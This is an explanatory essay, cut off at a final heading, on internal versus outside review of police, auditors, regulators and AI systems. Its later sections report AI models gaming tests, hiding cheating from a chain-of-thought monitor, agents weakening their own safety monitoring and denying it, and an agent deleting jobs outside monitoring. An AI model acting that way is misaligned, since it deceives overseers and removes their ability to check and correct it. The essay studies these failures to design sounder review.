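If internal investigators clear their colleagues too readily, outsiders who examine the same cases should find fault more often. The cleanest test would give every case to both an internal and an outside investigator, without letting either see the other's work. Most research on police oversight instead compares different cities or different groups of cases, which makes it hard to tell how much the choice of reviewer affects the findings.

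### Five forms of outside review

*Arrested Oversight* (Clarke, 2009) defines civilian oversight as government institutions that let people who are not sworn officers influence police policy or the handling of complaints. These institutions do very different jobs, and courts also oversee some police forces.

| Form | What the outsiders do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receive complaints and decide which to pass on | Portland, Oregon |
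| Investigation | Gather evidence and reach findings | Albuquerque; New York City |
| Review of findings | Read a finished internal case and agree or object | Charlotte; Suffolk County, New York |
| Appeal | Reconsider a case when the complainant is dissatisfied | England and Wales |
| Court-supervised monitoring | Check whether a whole force carries out reforms that a judge can enforce | US forces under consent decrees |

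Some reviewing bodies do several of these jobs. Reviewing bodies also differ in what evidence they can obtain, whether they can reopen a finding, and whether anyone has to act on their conclusions.

Ordinary courts also review police conduct, but only some of it. Clarke cites a study in which trained observers watched officers carry out 115 searches, 34 of which were unconstitutional. In 31 of the 34, officers neither arrested anyone nor issued a summons, so no criminal court would have examined the search. After a scandal, cities often create oversight bodies to review the conduct that courts miss, then neglect them once the crisis has passed.

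### Eight American cities

In *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, Terrill and Ingram (2015) compared five ways of handling complaints. They collected two years of records from each of eight police departments, dated between 2004 and 2008. They counted each accusation against each officer as a separate allegation, so one complaint could contain several. The departments investigated 5,563 allegations and sustained 10.9% of them, but only 1.9% of those about improper force.

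| Who handled complaints | Cities | Allegations | Sustained | Odds of a sustained finding, compared with internal affairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs alone | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 1,967 | 11.8% | – |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% | No detectable difference |
| The same, with citizen review of findings | Charlotte, Knoxville, St. Petersburg | 769 | 18.6% | 78% higher |
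| The same, with independent intake | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% | 80% lower |
| Internal affairs and independent investigators | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% | No detectable difference |

The last column adjusts for whether an allegation concerned force or discourtesy, since departments rarely sustained either. Odds are the chance of a sustained finding divided by the chance of any other outcome, so 78% higher odds does not mean 78% more sustained findings. For an allegation that involved neither force nor discourtesy, the results imply about a 17% chance of a sustained finding with internal affairs alone and 26% with citizen review.

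The citizen boards in those three cities only reviewed final decisions or heard appeals. Terrill and Ingram suggest that a department may be less inclined to dismiss a complaint if it knows outsiders will check the decision. If so, a board could change findings without overturning any, but the study did not test this explanation.

The evidence on independent investigators is limited. Within Albuquerque, the independent office had 20% lower odds of sustaining an allegation than internal affairs, but the margin of error runs from about 50% lower to nearly 30% higher. The office took the serious allegations and left minor ones to internal affairs, and the researchers had no direct measure of seriousness to adjust for this. A citizen board also reviewed outcomes in Albuquerque, so the city was not a pure test of independent investigation.

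Portland was the only city with independent intake, and many of its cases were still undecided, but these probably do not explain its low rate. The researchers excluded at most 333 allegations from the odds calculation across all eight cities. Even if all of them were from Portland, the city would have had to sustain more than a third of them to match Columbus.

Portland's lower odds of sustaining an allegation may partly reflect who investigated. Its intake office passed most complaints to internal affairs, which left about 80% of all allegations to the officers' own commanders. Across the study, commanders had 39% lower odds of sustaining an allegation than internal affairs. They may have been too close to the officers to judge them impartially, or they may have understood the evidence better and cleared them correctly. But after the researchers adjusted for who investigated, Portland's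 odds were still 70% below Columbus's. Portland residents may also have been more willing to complain, including about conduct that broke no rule.

The study's main weakness is that it covers thousands of allegations but only eight cities, and three of the five arrangements existed in just one city each. Any local difference, such as how easy it was to complain, how busy the investigators were or how well the officers behaved, could look like an effect of the review system. The evidence for citizen review is somewhat better because all three cities that used it had higher odds of sustaining an allegation than Columbus. But a higher sustained rate could mean either that departments caught more misconduct or that they wrongly faulted more officers, and the researchers had no way to tell which allegations were true.

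### A national comparison that points the other way

*Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman, 2006) analysed a US government survey of 798 large law enforcement agencies, which received 26,556 complaints about force in 2002. City police departments with a civilian review board sustained 6% of these complaints, compared with 11% at those without one.

The boards may not have caused the difference. Departments with boards received 158 force complaints on average, compared with 18 for the others, so they were probably much larger. Departments with at least 1,000 officers sustained complaints at roughly half the rate of smaller ones. Cities that create boards after a scandal may also have already had worse relations with the public, and a board may encourage people to bring complaints that are hard to prove. Many of the boards were also weak, and only about one in four could investigate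 independently and subpoena evidence or testimony.

The other outcomes make the boards look better. Departments with boards declared 41% of complaints unfounded or the officer exonerated, compared with 57% in departments without them. Departments with boards also left more complaints unresolved, ruling 42% "not sustained" compared with 25%. Among complaints that ended in a definite finding for or against the officer, about 13% were sustained in departments with boards and 16% in those without, a much smaller gap than the 6% and 11% for all complaints.

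The figures may be too unreliable for any of these comparisons. Hickman later re-examined the survey with a colleague, and *National Data on Citizen Complaints About Police Use of Force* (2015) concludes that the survey has serious measurement flaws and is unfit for comparing agencies. According to USA Today Network, some agencies had reported all complaints, not just those about force, and others had included internal investigations. Terrill and Ingram's study is smaller, but it is better evidence because they checked how each department handled complaints and coded all the records in the same way.

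### Appeals in England and Wales

In England and Wales, complainants can ask for a review of how a police force handled their complaint. Between late 2012 and early 2020, either the force's own chief officer or a national independent body decided these appeals. The national body was the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) until 2018, when the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) replaced it. This arrangement allows a comparison between insiders and outsiders who were doing much the same job.

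The table shows what share of appeals against police investigations succeeded. The figures come from Police Professional's *IPCC upholds more complaints than ever*, the IPCC's *Inconsistency in complaints handling across police forces* (2016), and the IOPC's *Police complaints* and *Police Complaints Statistics for England and Wales 2024/25*.

| Year | Local reviewer | Upheld by local reviewer | Upheld by national body |
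|---|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | None | – | 31% |
| 2015/16 | Police force | 19% | 41% |
| 2018/19 | Police force | 12% of 673 | 38% of 1,310 |
| 2024/25 | Elected local body | 29% of 284 | 30% of 903 |

In 2018/19, the national body, the IOPC, was about three times as likely as a chief officer to uphold an appeal against an investigation. The gap was wider for appeals against local resolution, a less formal process that forces used to settle complaints. Chief officers upheld 16% of 2,416 such appeals, and the IOPC upheld 67% of 70.

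However, the two heard different cases. A legal test determined who heard each appeal, and appeals about more serious complaints generally went to the national body. If those appeals were also more likely to have merit, chief officers would have upheld a smaller share even if they were perfectly fair.

The totals are compatible with this explanation. In 2018/19, chief officers and the IOPC together upheld 576 of 1,983 investigation appeals, or 29%. That is close to the 31% that the national body upheld in 2011/12, before chief officers heard any appeals. Splitting the same appeals into stronger and weaker groups would give each group a different rate but leave the overall rate unchanged. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the figures are seven years apart and forces were investigating a smaller share of complaints by 2018/19.

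Since a reform in February 2020, elected police and crime commissioners and mayors have decided the appeals, now called reviews, that chief officers used to decide. In the first full year they upheld 19% of reviews of investigated complaints, according to Police Professional's *IOPC publishes figures on 2020/21 police complaints*, while the IOPC upheld 32% of the reviews it handled. By 2024/25, the two rates for investigated complaints were nearly equal.

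This is consistent with reviewers outside the force being less lenient, but the reform also changed the rules for complaints. Reviewers now ask whether the handling or outcome was "reasonable and proportionate". The 29% is also based on only 284 cases, 138 of which came from one force, Thames Valley. A gap remained in the much larger group of complaints that forces had handled without an investigation. Local bodies found fault in 21% of 3,747 of these, and the IOPC in 29% of 1,112.

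Local bodies differed far more from one another than from the IOPC. Among complaints handled without an investigation, the local reviewer found fault in 4% of 163 cases in Leicestershire and 44% of 426 cases involving London's Metropolitan Police. The IOPC found fault in 26% of the 271 Metropolitan Police cases it reviewed. So reviewers outside the force are not necessarily strict, and a national reviewer is not always stricter than a local one.

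A successful appeal means that a complaint was mishandled in some way, not necessarily that the officer was guilty. Of the 492 investigation appeals that the IOPC upheld in 2018/19, 84% succeeded at least partly because of faults in the investigation's findings, and 41% at least partly because the force had told the complainant too little. The Independent reported that, in earlier cases, the IPCC found that police had failed to interview complainants properly or follow up lines of inquiry. The success rate also doesn't apply to all police investigations, because only dissatisfied people appeal.

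If the national body upholds an appeal, it can order a new investigation or replace the force's findings with its own, but an elected local reviewer can only recommend a remedy.

### What video changed in New York

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) can investigate a case without relying on the police department's account. Its civilian staff interview complainants, witnesses and officers, and collect documents and video. A panel of board members then decides whether to substantiate (the board's term for "sustain") each allegation.

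Body cameras have given these investigators much better evidence. In the decade before most officers wore them, the board could not identify 21% of the officers involved in its cases, according to Newsday. The board told the city council that the share of complaints closed as "unable to determine" was nearly 20 percentage points lower in 2024 than the average for that decade (citymeetings.nyc, *Improvements in investigation quality and use of body worn camera footage*, 2025).

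Video can clear an officer as well as show misconduct, so fewer unresolved cases doesn't necessarily mean more findings of misconduct. *Vote for the CCRB in 2025*, an independent analysis of the board's data, finds that the board is more likely to substantiate complaints when footage is available. This does not show how much of the difference the footage causes, because cameras were introduced recently and the board has substantiated unusually many complaints since 2021, perhaps for other reasons.

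One case in the CCRB's *Annual Report 2025* shows how an independent record can supply facts missing from a person's own account. An officer told investigators he did not recall kicking a man whom his colleagues had dragged out of a police station, but video showed him kicking the man's leg twice. When investigators played him the footage, he said it did not refresh his memory. The board found that he had kicked the man and had made a misleading statement about it.

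Reviewers without a record of what happened may be unable to reach their own finding. In Suffolk County, New York, a civilian committee reviewed 268 internal affairs findings between June 2024 and May 2025 and agreed with 87.4% of them. Newsday reports that the committee could not agree when internal affairs had closed a complaint as unsubstantiated because camera footage or sound was missing. Internal affairs has since agreed to treat an officer's failure to turn on a camera as a separate allegation of misconduct.

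The 87.4% could mean that the internal findings were usually right, or that the committee had too little independent evidence to dispute them. An outside reviewer of an AI system would face the same difficulty if the developer provided a summary of the model's actions but had not kept the transcripts.

Better evidence also takes longer to examine. Gothamist's *NYPD misconduct complaints surge but many cases dismissed, watchdog report finds* (2025) notes that investigators at New York's police review board have to look through thousands of hours of video. The board took an average of 408 days to complete an investigation in 2024, and longer when it found misconduct. It was also short of investigators, and in 2025 it closed some types of complaint without fully investigating them.

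### When the department has the last word

The board can recommend discipline, but New York's police commissioner makes the final decision. The board measures how often the commissioner imposes a penalty at least as severe as the one it recommended. This "concurrence rate" was 30% in 2024, a record low, and 84% in 2025.

The change was mostly due to a deadline. Disciplinary proceedings must generally begin within 18 months of an incident. In 2024, the department dismissed 890 cases that the CCRB had substantiated, saying they had arrived too close to the deadline. The CCRB says it had finished 337 of them more than two months before the deadline. The other 553 must have arrived with two months or less to spare, so the CCRB's slow investigations also contributed. Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended the practice in 2025.

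A decision inside the department therefore gave the board's findings very different consequences from one year to the next. This change shows up in the concurrence rate but not in the number of complaints the board substantiated. However, the concurrence rate measures whether the commissioner accepted the recommended penalty, not whether the finding was right.

The Police Benevolent Association, a union for New York police officers, argues that many of the findings are trivial. It points out that 919 of the 2,180 allegations substantiated in 2025 concerned minor discourtesy, failing to hand out a business card, or turning on a camera late. This is a fair objection to using the total to measure serious misconduct, and a commissioner might reasonably reject a harsh penalty for a small lapse. But the department attributed the 890 dismissals to lack of time, not to the misconduct being minor.

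The mix of allegations also makes it hard to compare the board with internal investigators elsewhere. By the union's count, the board substantiated about 15% of the allegations it closed in 2025, a much higher rate than the Los Angeles police department's for complaints from the public. But San Francisco's outside agency sustains about as small a share as the Los Angeles police do, so outside investigation does not always produce a high rate.

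Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position to New York's board. It had good access to evidence about its July incident, but Anthropic was still free to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first.

### Court-supervised reform

A consent decree gives outsiders more power over what a police force does next. Under a 1994 law, the US Justice Department can sue a force for a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a reform agreement that a federal judge approves and can enforce. An independent monitor reviews the force's records and practices and reports to the judge, sometimes for a decade or more. The monitor mainly checks whether the force is changing its training, supervision and complaint system, rather than deciding individual complaints again.

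Researchers studying these agreements have mostly measured harm, not whether investigators reach the right findings. In a 2017 study of 23 police forces, Zachary Powell, Michele Bisaccia Meitl and John Worrall found that civil rights lawsuits fell by 23% to 36% after federal intervention. Li Sian Goh reported in 2020 that federal investigations alone had no clear effect on how many people police killed, but that consent decrees with court-appointed monitors were associated with 29% fewer deaths. This suggests that continued supervision matters more than the initial finding of fault.

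Neither study is a controlled experiment. The Justice Department tends to intervene when a force is doing especially badly, so some improvement might have followed anyway. Forces that agree to a monitor may also differ from those that do not.

Outside scrutiny can also do harm. In a 2020 study of federal investigations of police forces, Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found that most did not increase crime. But in five cities where an investigation followed a widely publicised incident of police violence, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They think the most likely reason is that officers sharply reduced their contact with the public. In Chicago, police stops fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation began.

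## How reviewers become dependent on those they review

An outside reviewer can start out independent and gradually come to serve the interests of those it reviews. Economists and political scientists call this "capture". They developed the idea to explain why government agencies often protect the industries they regulate, but it also applies to accountants, safety inspectors and police boards.

The idea of regulatory capture is most closely associated with a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Each firm in a small industry may gain a lot from a favourable rule, so it has good reason to lobby. The cost falls on millions of customers,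 who each lose too little to organise against it.

Later accounts of regulatory capture are less sweeping. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) surveys models in which firms influence regulators through job prospects, selective information or threats. Moss and Carpenter argue that the most extreme claims are no longer backed by compelling evidence, and that capture varies in degree and kind. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, explains that they define capture narrowly because many people allege it without showing what caused it. Under their definition, regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public, and the industry must have deliberately caused this.

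### Routes to dependence

Payment is the most obvious source of dependence. An auditor whose clients can take their business elsewhere has a reason to keep them happy. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

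The power to appoint and dismiss reviewers can make them dependent without any payment. A reviewer who expects to lose the job over a critical report may soften it, even if nobody has made a threat.

Staff may also go easy on organisations they hope to work for, even without a secret agreement, because they can see which former colleagues got good jobs. But the prospect of a job can also make reviewers stricter, if employers want people who have shown they know the rules. In a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that, on the whole, those who later joined law firms defending companies had enforced the rules more aggressively. Chicago Booth Review notes that critics of this "revolving door" long relied on anecdotes, which researchers are now replacing with data.

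Reviewers can also depend on the people they review for information. In one group of models that Dal Bó describes, a government relies on a regulator to learn what a firm knows about itself, which gives the firm a reason to reward the regulator for keeping quiet about damaging findings. In practice, a firm may not need to offer anything, because it can cooperate less with a reviewer who criticises it.

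Finally, reviewers can become dependent by adopting the outlook of those they review, even when they have nothing to gain. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs. Auditors may come to see a risky practice as normal because everyone they work with does.

### A test of capture in Queensland

A reviewer can be weak without being captured by those it reviews. In *Civilian oversight of police*, Prenzler (2000) looked for evidence of capture in Queensland, Australia, where the Criminal Justice Commission oversaw the police. He analysed reports on significant issues involving the two organisations.

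Prenzler found no confirmed case of direct capture. The commission sometimes enforced the rules zealously, but it was generally reluctant to enforce them or to give the police directions. It was also exposed to capture because it used investigators on loan from the police, ran joint operations with them against organised crime, and had a role in helping police managers. Audits of its investigations suggested that police involvement contributed to the large number of complaints that dropped out of the process.

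But other causes could explain much of this weakness. Prenzler pointed to a policy of appeasement, an overly legalistic culture and poor quality control. He recommended separating the commission more clearly from the police, checking the quality of its work, and ending its role in helping police managers. In later work, he reported that inquiries often found that oversight agencies lacked the powers or resources to counteract bias. He considered Northern Ireland's police ombudsman the only system with substantial independence.

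Case studies like this can identify pressures on a reviewer, but they can't show what the reviewer would have found without those pressures. Finding that out requires comparing similar cases reviewed under different arrangements.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran such a comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator.

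Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid them. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

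The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
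- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A simple model shows why these changes might work together. Let *B* be what an auditor gains by pleasing the plant, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *L* what the auditor then loses. An auditor who cares only about money will file a false report when

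$$B > qL$$

If the chance of being caught, *q*, is 20%, the loss *L* must be more than five times the gain *B* to deter a false report. Random assignment and central payment reduce *B* because the plant can no longer hire or fire the auditor. The repeat visits raise *q*, and linking pay to accuracy raises *L*. Raising the fee alone might achieve little, because an auditor could keep the extra money and file the same report.

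Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent measurements. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
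| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. 44% of readings were really over the limit but auditors reported only about 15% as over, so they caught at most 35% of violations. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, and auditors caught at most about 86% of violations.

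The pattern of readings suggests that auditors under the old system were making numbers up. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. A reading just inside the limit keeps the plant out of trouble and is less likely to look suspicious than a very low one. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because inventing an ordinary result cost less than measuring a good one.

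In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. The firms' behaviour depended on the terms of the job, which suggests that vetting auditors for good character would not have been enough.

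About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the researchers could not detect a change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

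The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times. More accurate audits therefore changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

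The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had a repeat visit also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that repeat visits could happen there too. But neither comparison was randomised. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that changing who pays an auditor is enough.

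About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, and the study lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and the people checking them might have begun to collude. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Regulators sometimes hand part of a review to the company being reviewed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner but lacks the staff to check every detail, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this work at the company, and it also chose them when it developed the 737 MAX.

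The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the company had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this change.

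A congressional investigation the same year found several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation was only one cause of the failure, since an FAA engineer who received the same incomplete documents might also have approved the design. But the people best placed to notice that something was missing worked for Boeing, so the FAA depended on the company for its information and many of its reviewers.

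Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and by banning interference with their work. In 2019, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for newly built MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The reforms limit Boeing's influence over these reviewers, but Boeing still pays them because the FAA lacks the staff to do all the work itself.

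### Removing the inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general, including the one who examined the MAX certification, to investigate federal agencies from within. The law requires them to be independent, and agency officials may not block their investigations. But the president can remove an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons.

On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired many inspectors general at once. Counts range from 17 to 19, and Lawfare reports that only two in cabinet-level agencies kept their jobs. Those fired received a two-sentence email that gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that eight of them brought.

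In September 2025, a judge found that President Trump had broken the law by firing eight government watchdogs, but she refused to reinstate them. As CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* explains, she ruled that they had not shown irreparable harm, because the president could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. The legal protection therefore gave them little security.

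The judge postponed the remaining claims until the Supreme Court decided a related case. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The inspectors general's lawsuit was still listed as ongoing in July.

NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, published in August 2026, reports that inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Their offices had lost almost 20% of their staff on average. Fewer staff would produce fewer reports even if nobody had become more lenient, so these totals alone are not evidence of capture.

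Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before she became the department's inspector general. Her office used to publish early alerts about especially alarming problems. She ended them after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff, according to two people familiar with the decision. Mason confirmed she had ended the alerts but said they were burdensome and had little impact. She also removed sections on the loss of primary care doctors from a report, saying they were outside its scope. She maintains that her office is independent and that she makes the final decisions.

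Some agencies also withheld information. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing "management preference". Its inspector general was one of the two at cabinet departments who had kept their jobs, so protection from dismissal would not have been enough to ensure access to information.

Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the belief that Trump controls the inspectors general "largely, but not entirely, correct" and blames Congress for much of the problem. It also reports that the inspectors general's council has elected Mason to lead it. According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), the administration put a hold on the council's funding in 2025, and in August 2026 a bill to abolish the council was moving through the House. In November, Lerner wrote in *The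 identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (2026) that the debate over how to fix the system was reaching a decisive point.

Civilian oversight of the police has also weakened. A Florida law that took effect in July 2024 bars cities and counties from having civilian boards oversee misconduct investigations. Police chiefs and sheriffs can still create boards to review policies, but they appoint the members, and each board must include at least one retired officer. In May 2025, the US Justice Department moved to abandon proposed consent decrees with the police in Louisville and Minneapolis, and closed investigations of six other forces.

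These cases differ from Stigler's account of capture, in which an industry wins over its regulator. Here, elected politicians changed the system openly, arguing that the old one was unfair to officers or obstructed elected leaders. Whatever their motive, a board that a police chief appoints has less freedom to criticise that chief.

### When an AI developer controls the reviewer

An AI developer usually has more control over its reviewer than the Gujarat plants had over theirs. The developer can choose the reviewing model, train it, write its instructions, decide which transcripts it sees and replace it at any time.

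This control can lead to lenient reviews even though the model has no fee to protect. Suppose a developer compares two reviewers and chooses the one that flags fewer decisions, believing that it raises fewer false alarms. As the earlier example of two reviewers showed, that reviewer may instead miss more failures. A plant that shops around for a favourable report gets a similar result, but does so deliberately.

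Instructions also affect reviewers' verdicts. Claude judges became far more accurate when the prompt changed which verdict would count against the model under review. A developer could accidentally influence a verdict just by explaining what the review is for.

Outside reviewers of AI are protected from some of these pressures, but not all. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still needs developers to provide models and transcripts, and its investigation of Anthropic's incidents can run past eight weeks only if both sides agree. A reviewer in that position may worry that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. There is no public evidence that this has changed METR's findings.

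### Learning to please the grader

A different problem arises when a developer uses a grader's scores to train the model under review by reinforcement learning. The score *S* that the grader gives an answer can be written as

$$S = Q + E$$

where *Q* is the real quality of the answer and *E* is the grader's error. Training rewards a higher *S*, whether it comes from better work or from work that the grader overrates. As real improvements become harder to find, exploiting the grader's errors may become the easier way to raise the score.

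For their 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it had to make a set of tests pass. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the program exit before the tests could run. The plan often appeared explicitly in its chain of thought.

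A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the work. When it could read both the chain of thought and the actions, it caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then used the monitor in training, reducing the model's reward whenever the monitor judged that the model's reasoning showed an intention to cheat.

Training against the monitor helped at first, and the model solved more tasks honestly. With further training, it went back to cheating but no longer revealed its plans in its chain of thought, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. The monitor's 95% catch rate therefore applied only to a model that had not been trained against it. The model in OpenAI's confessions experiment also learned to exploit a weak judge.

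This case only partly resembles capture, in which the reviewer changes and comes to serve those it reviews. GPT-4o stayed the same while the model under review learned what GPT-4o would overlook. Moss and Carpenter's definition of capture also requires the industry to act deliberately, and nobody intended this outcome. A closer comparison is a plant that runs its filters only on days when it expects an auditor. Duflo and colleagues recognised that plants could do this, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance.

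Independent funding or protection from dismissal would not have helped GPT-4o catch the cheating, because it was under no pressure to be lenient. A grader that had played no part in the training would have had a better chance, if it did not share GPT-4o's blind spots.

In a self-audit, the reviewer is the same model that learned to satisfy the grader. Training that teaches it to produce convincing but faulty work may also make it more willing to accept such work. A plant manager who fakes a reading knows that the filters were off, but a model reviewing its work in a new conversation may see only the convincing version.

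## Setting up and testing a review of an AI system's decisions

An organisation can reduce many of these problems by making certain choices before a review begins. If it waits until the results are in, it will know which choices give the more comfortable answer. For example, a company whose AI agent decides customers' refund requests might want to know how many of last year's decisions were wrong.

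### Before anyone reads a case

The company should start by writing down what counts as a failure, such as refusing a refund that its published policy grants or giving a customer a false reason for a correct refusal. The reviewer also needs the option to answer "cannot tell", so that decisions with incomplete transcripts aren't counted as sound. Two people can test the definition by applying it separately to the same 50 old cases. If they often disagree, the wording should be revised.

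A reviewer who writes a definition later can end up fitting it to what they have already found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers of its own models published in August, contains a rewritten threshold for AI that helps people develop novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" these people, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give significant help, but judged that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better. A reviewer can show the effect of such a change by applying both versions to the same evidence and publishing both answers.

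Next, the company needs records that the agent cannot alter. The software that runs the agent should write them to storage that the agent has no permission to change. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). As an easy extra safeguard, the company can compute a hash of each transcript (a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character) and give the list to someone outside the team.

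The transcript should include the agent's instructions, its reasoning, its commands and their results, and the model version. The company should also keep records the agent did not write, such as the payment system's own entries.

Without a record, investigators may be unable to explain even a known failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic. People found out only because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because the agent was working outside the monitoring system.

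It also helps to count the records. If the payment system shows 214,000 refund decisions and the archive holds 209,000 transcripts, someone has to look for the missing 5,000 before the review begins. A count like this might have helped Anthropic notice sooner that its first search for break-ins was incomplete.

The right reviewer depends on how much harm a missed failure could do. If a wrong decision costs a customer $20 and the customer can easily complain, the same model in a new conversation may be good enough. If a wrong decision could injure someone, the company needs a different model, a person or an outside body. Before choosing, the company should test every candidate on the same set of known failures and sound decisions, rather than pick the one that flags the fewest cases. It should also avoid telling a model reviewer what will happen to the agent after the verdict, since Claude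 judges sometimes mislabelled transcripts when given this information.

### Reading each case twice

The reviewer should see the work in a fresh context, with no author label, because models tend to judge an action more leniently in the conversation that produced it.

Each case then needs two readings. In the first, the reviewer sees the task, the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's reasoning or closing summary. In the second, a separate instance of the reviewer reads the full transcript without knowing the first verdict. Both are needed because reading the agent's reasoning led Anthropic's monitor to misjudge Mythos 5, but the same monitor needed the reasoning to catch the research model.

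A person should look at every case that either reading flags. Cases flagged only when the reasoning was hidden deserve particular attention, because the agent's explanation may have changed the verdict. In that explanation, the agent might cite a fact, such as a message in which the customer withdrew the request, or it might only assert that the customer no longer wanted the money.

The reasoning is weaker evidence if graders could see it during training, as OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o showed. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let this happen. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's estimate that this happened in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

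The reviewer should have the result of any available outside check as well as the transcript. For refunds, the purchase date and the policy text will settle many cases without judgement. Whoever designs the check should take the expected answer from the policy, not from the agent's output.

A lender can find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid by approving a small random share of the applications its model would have refused. It will lose money on some of these loans, and the method is unacceptable where a wrong approval could cause serious harm.

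### Who can reopen a case and who must act

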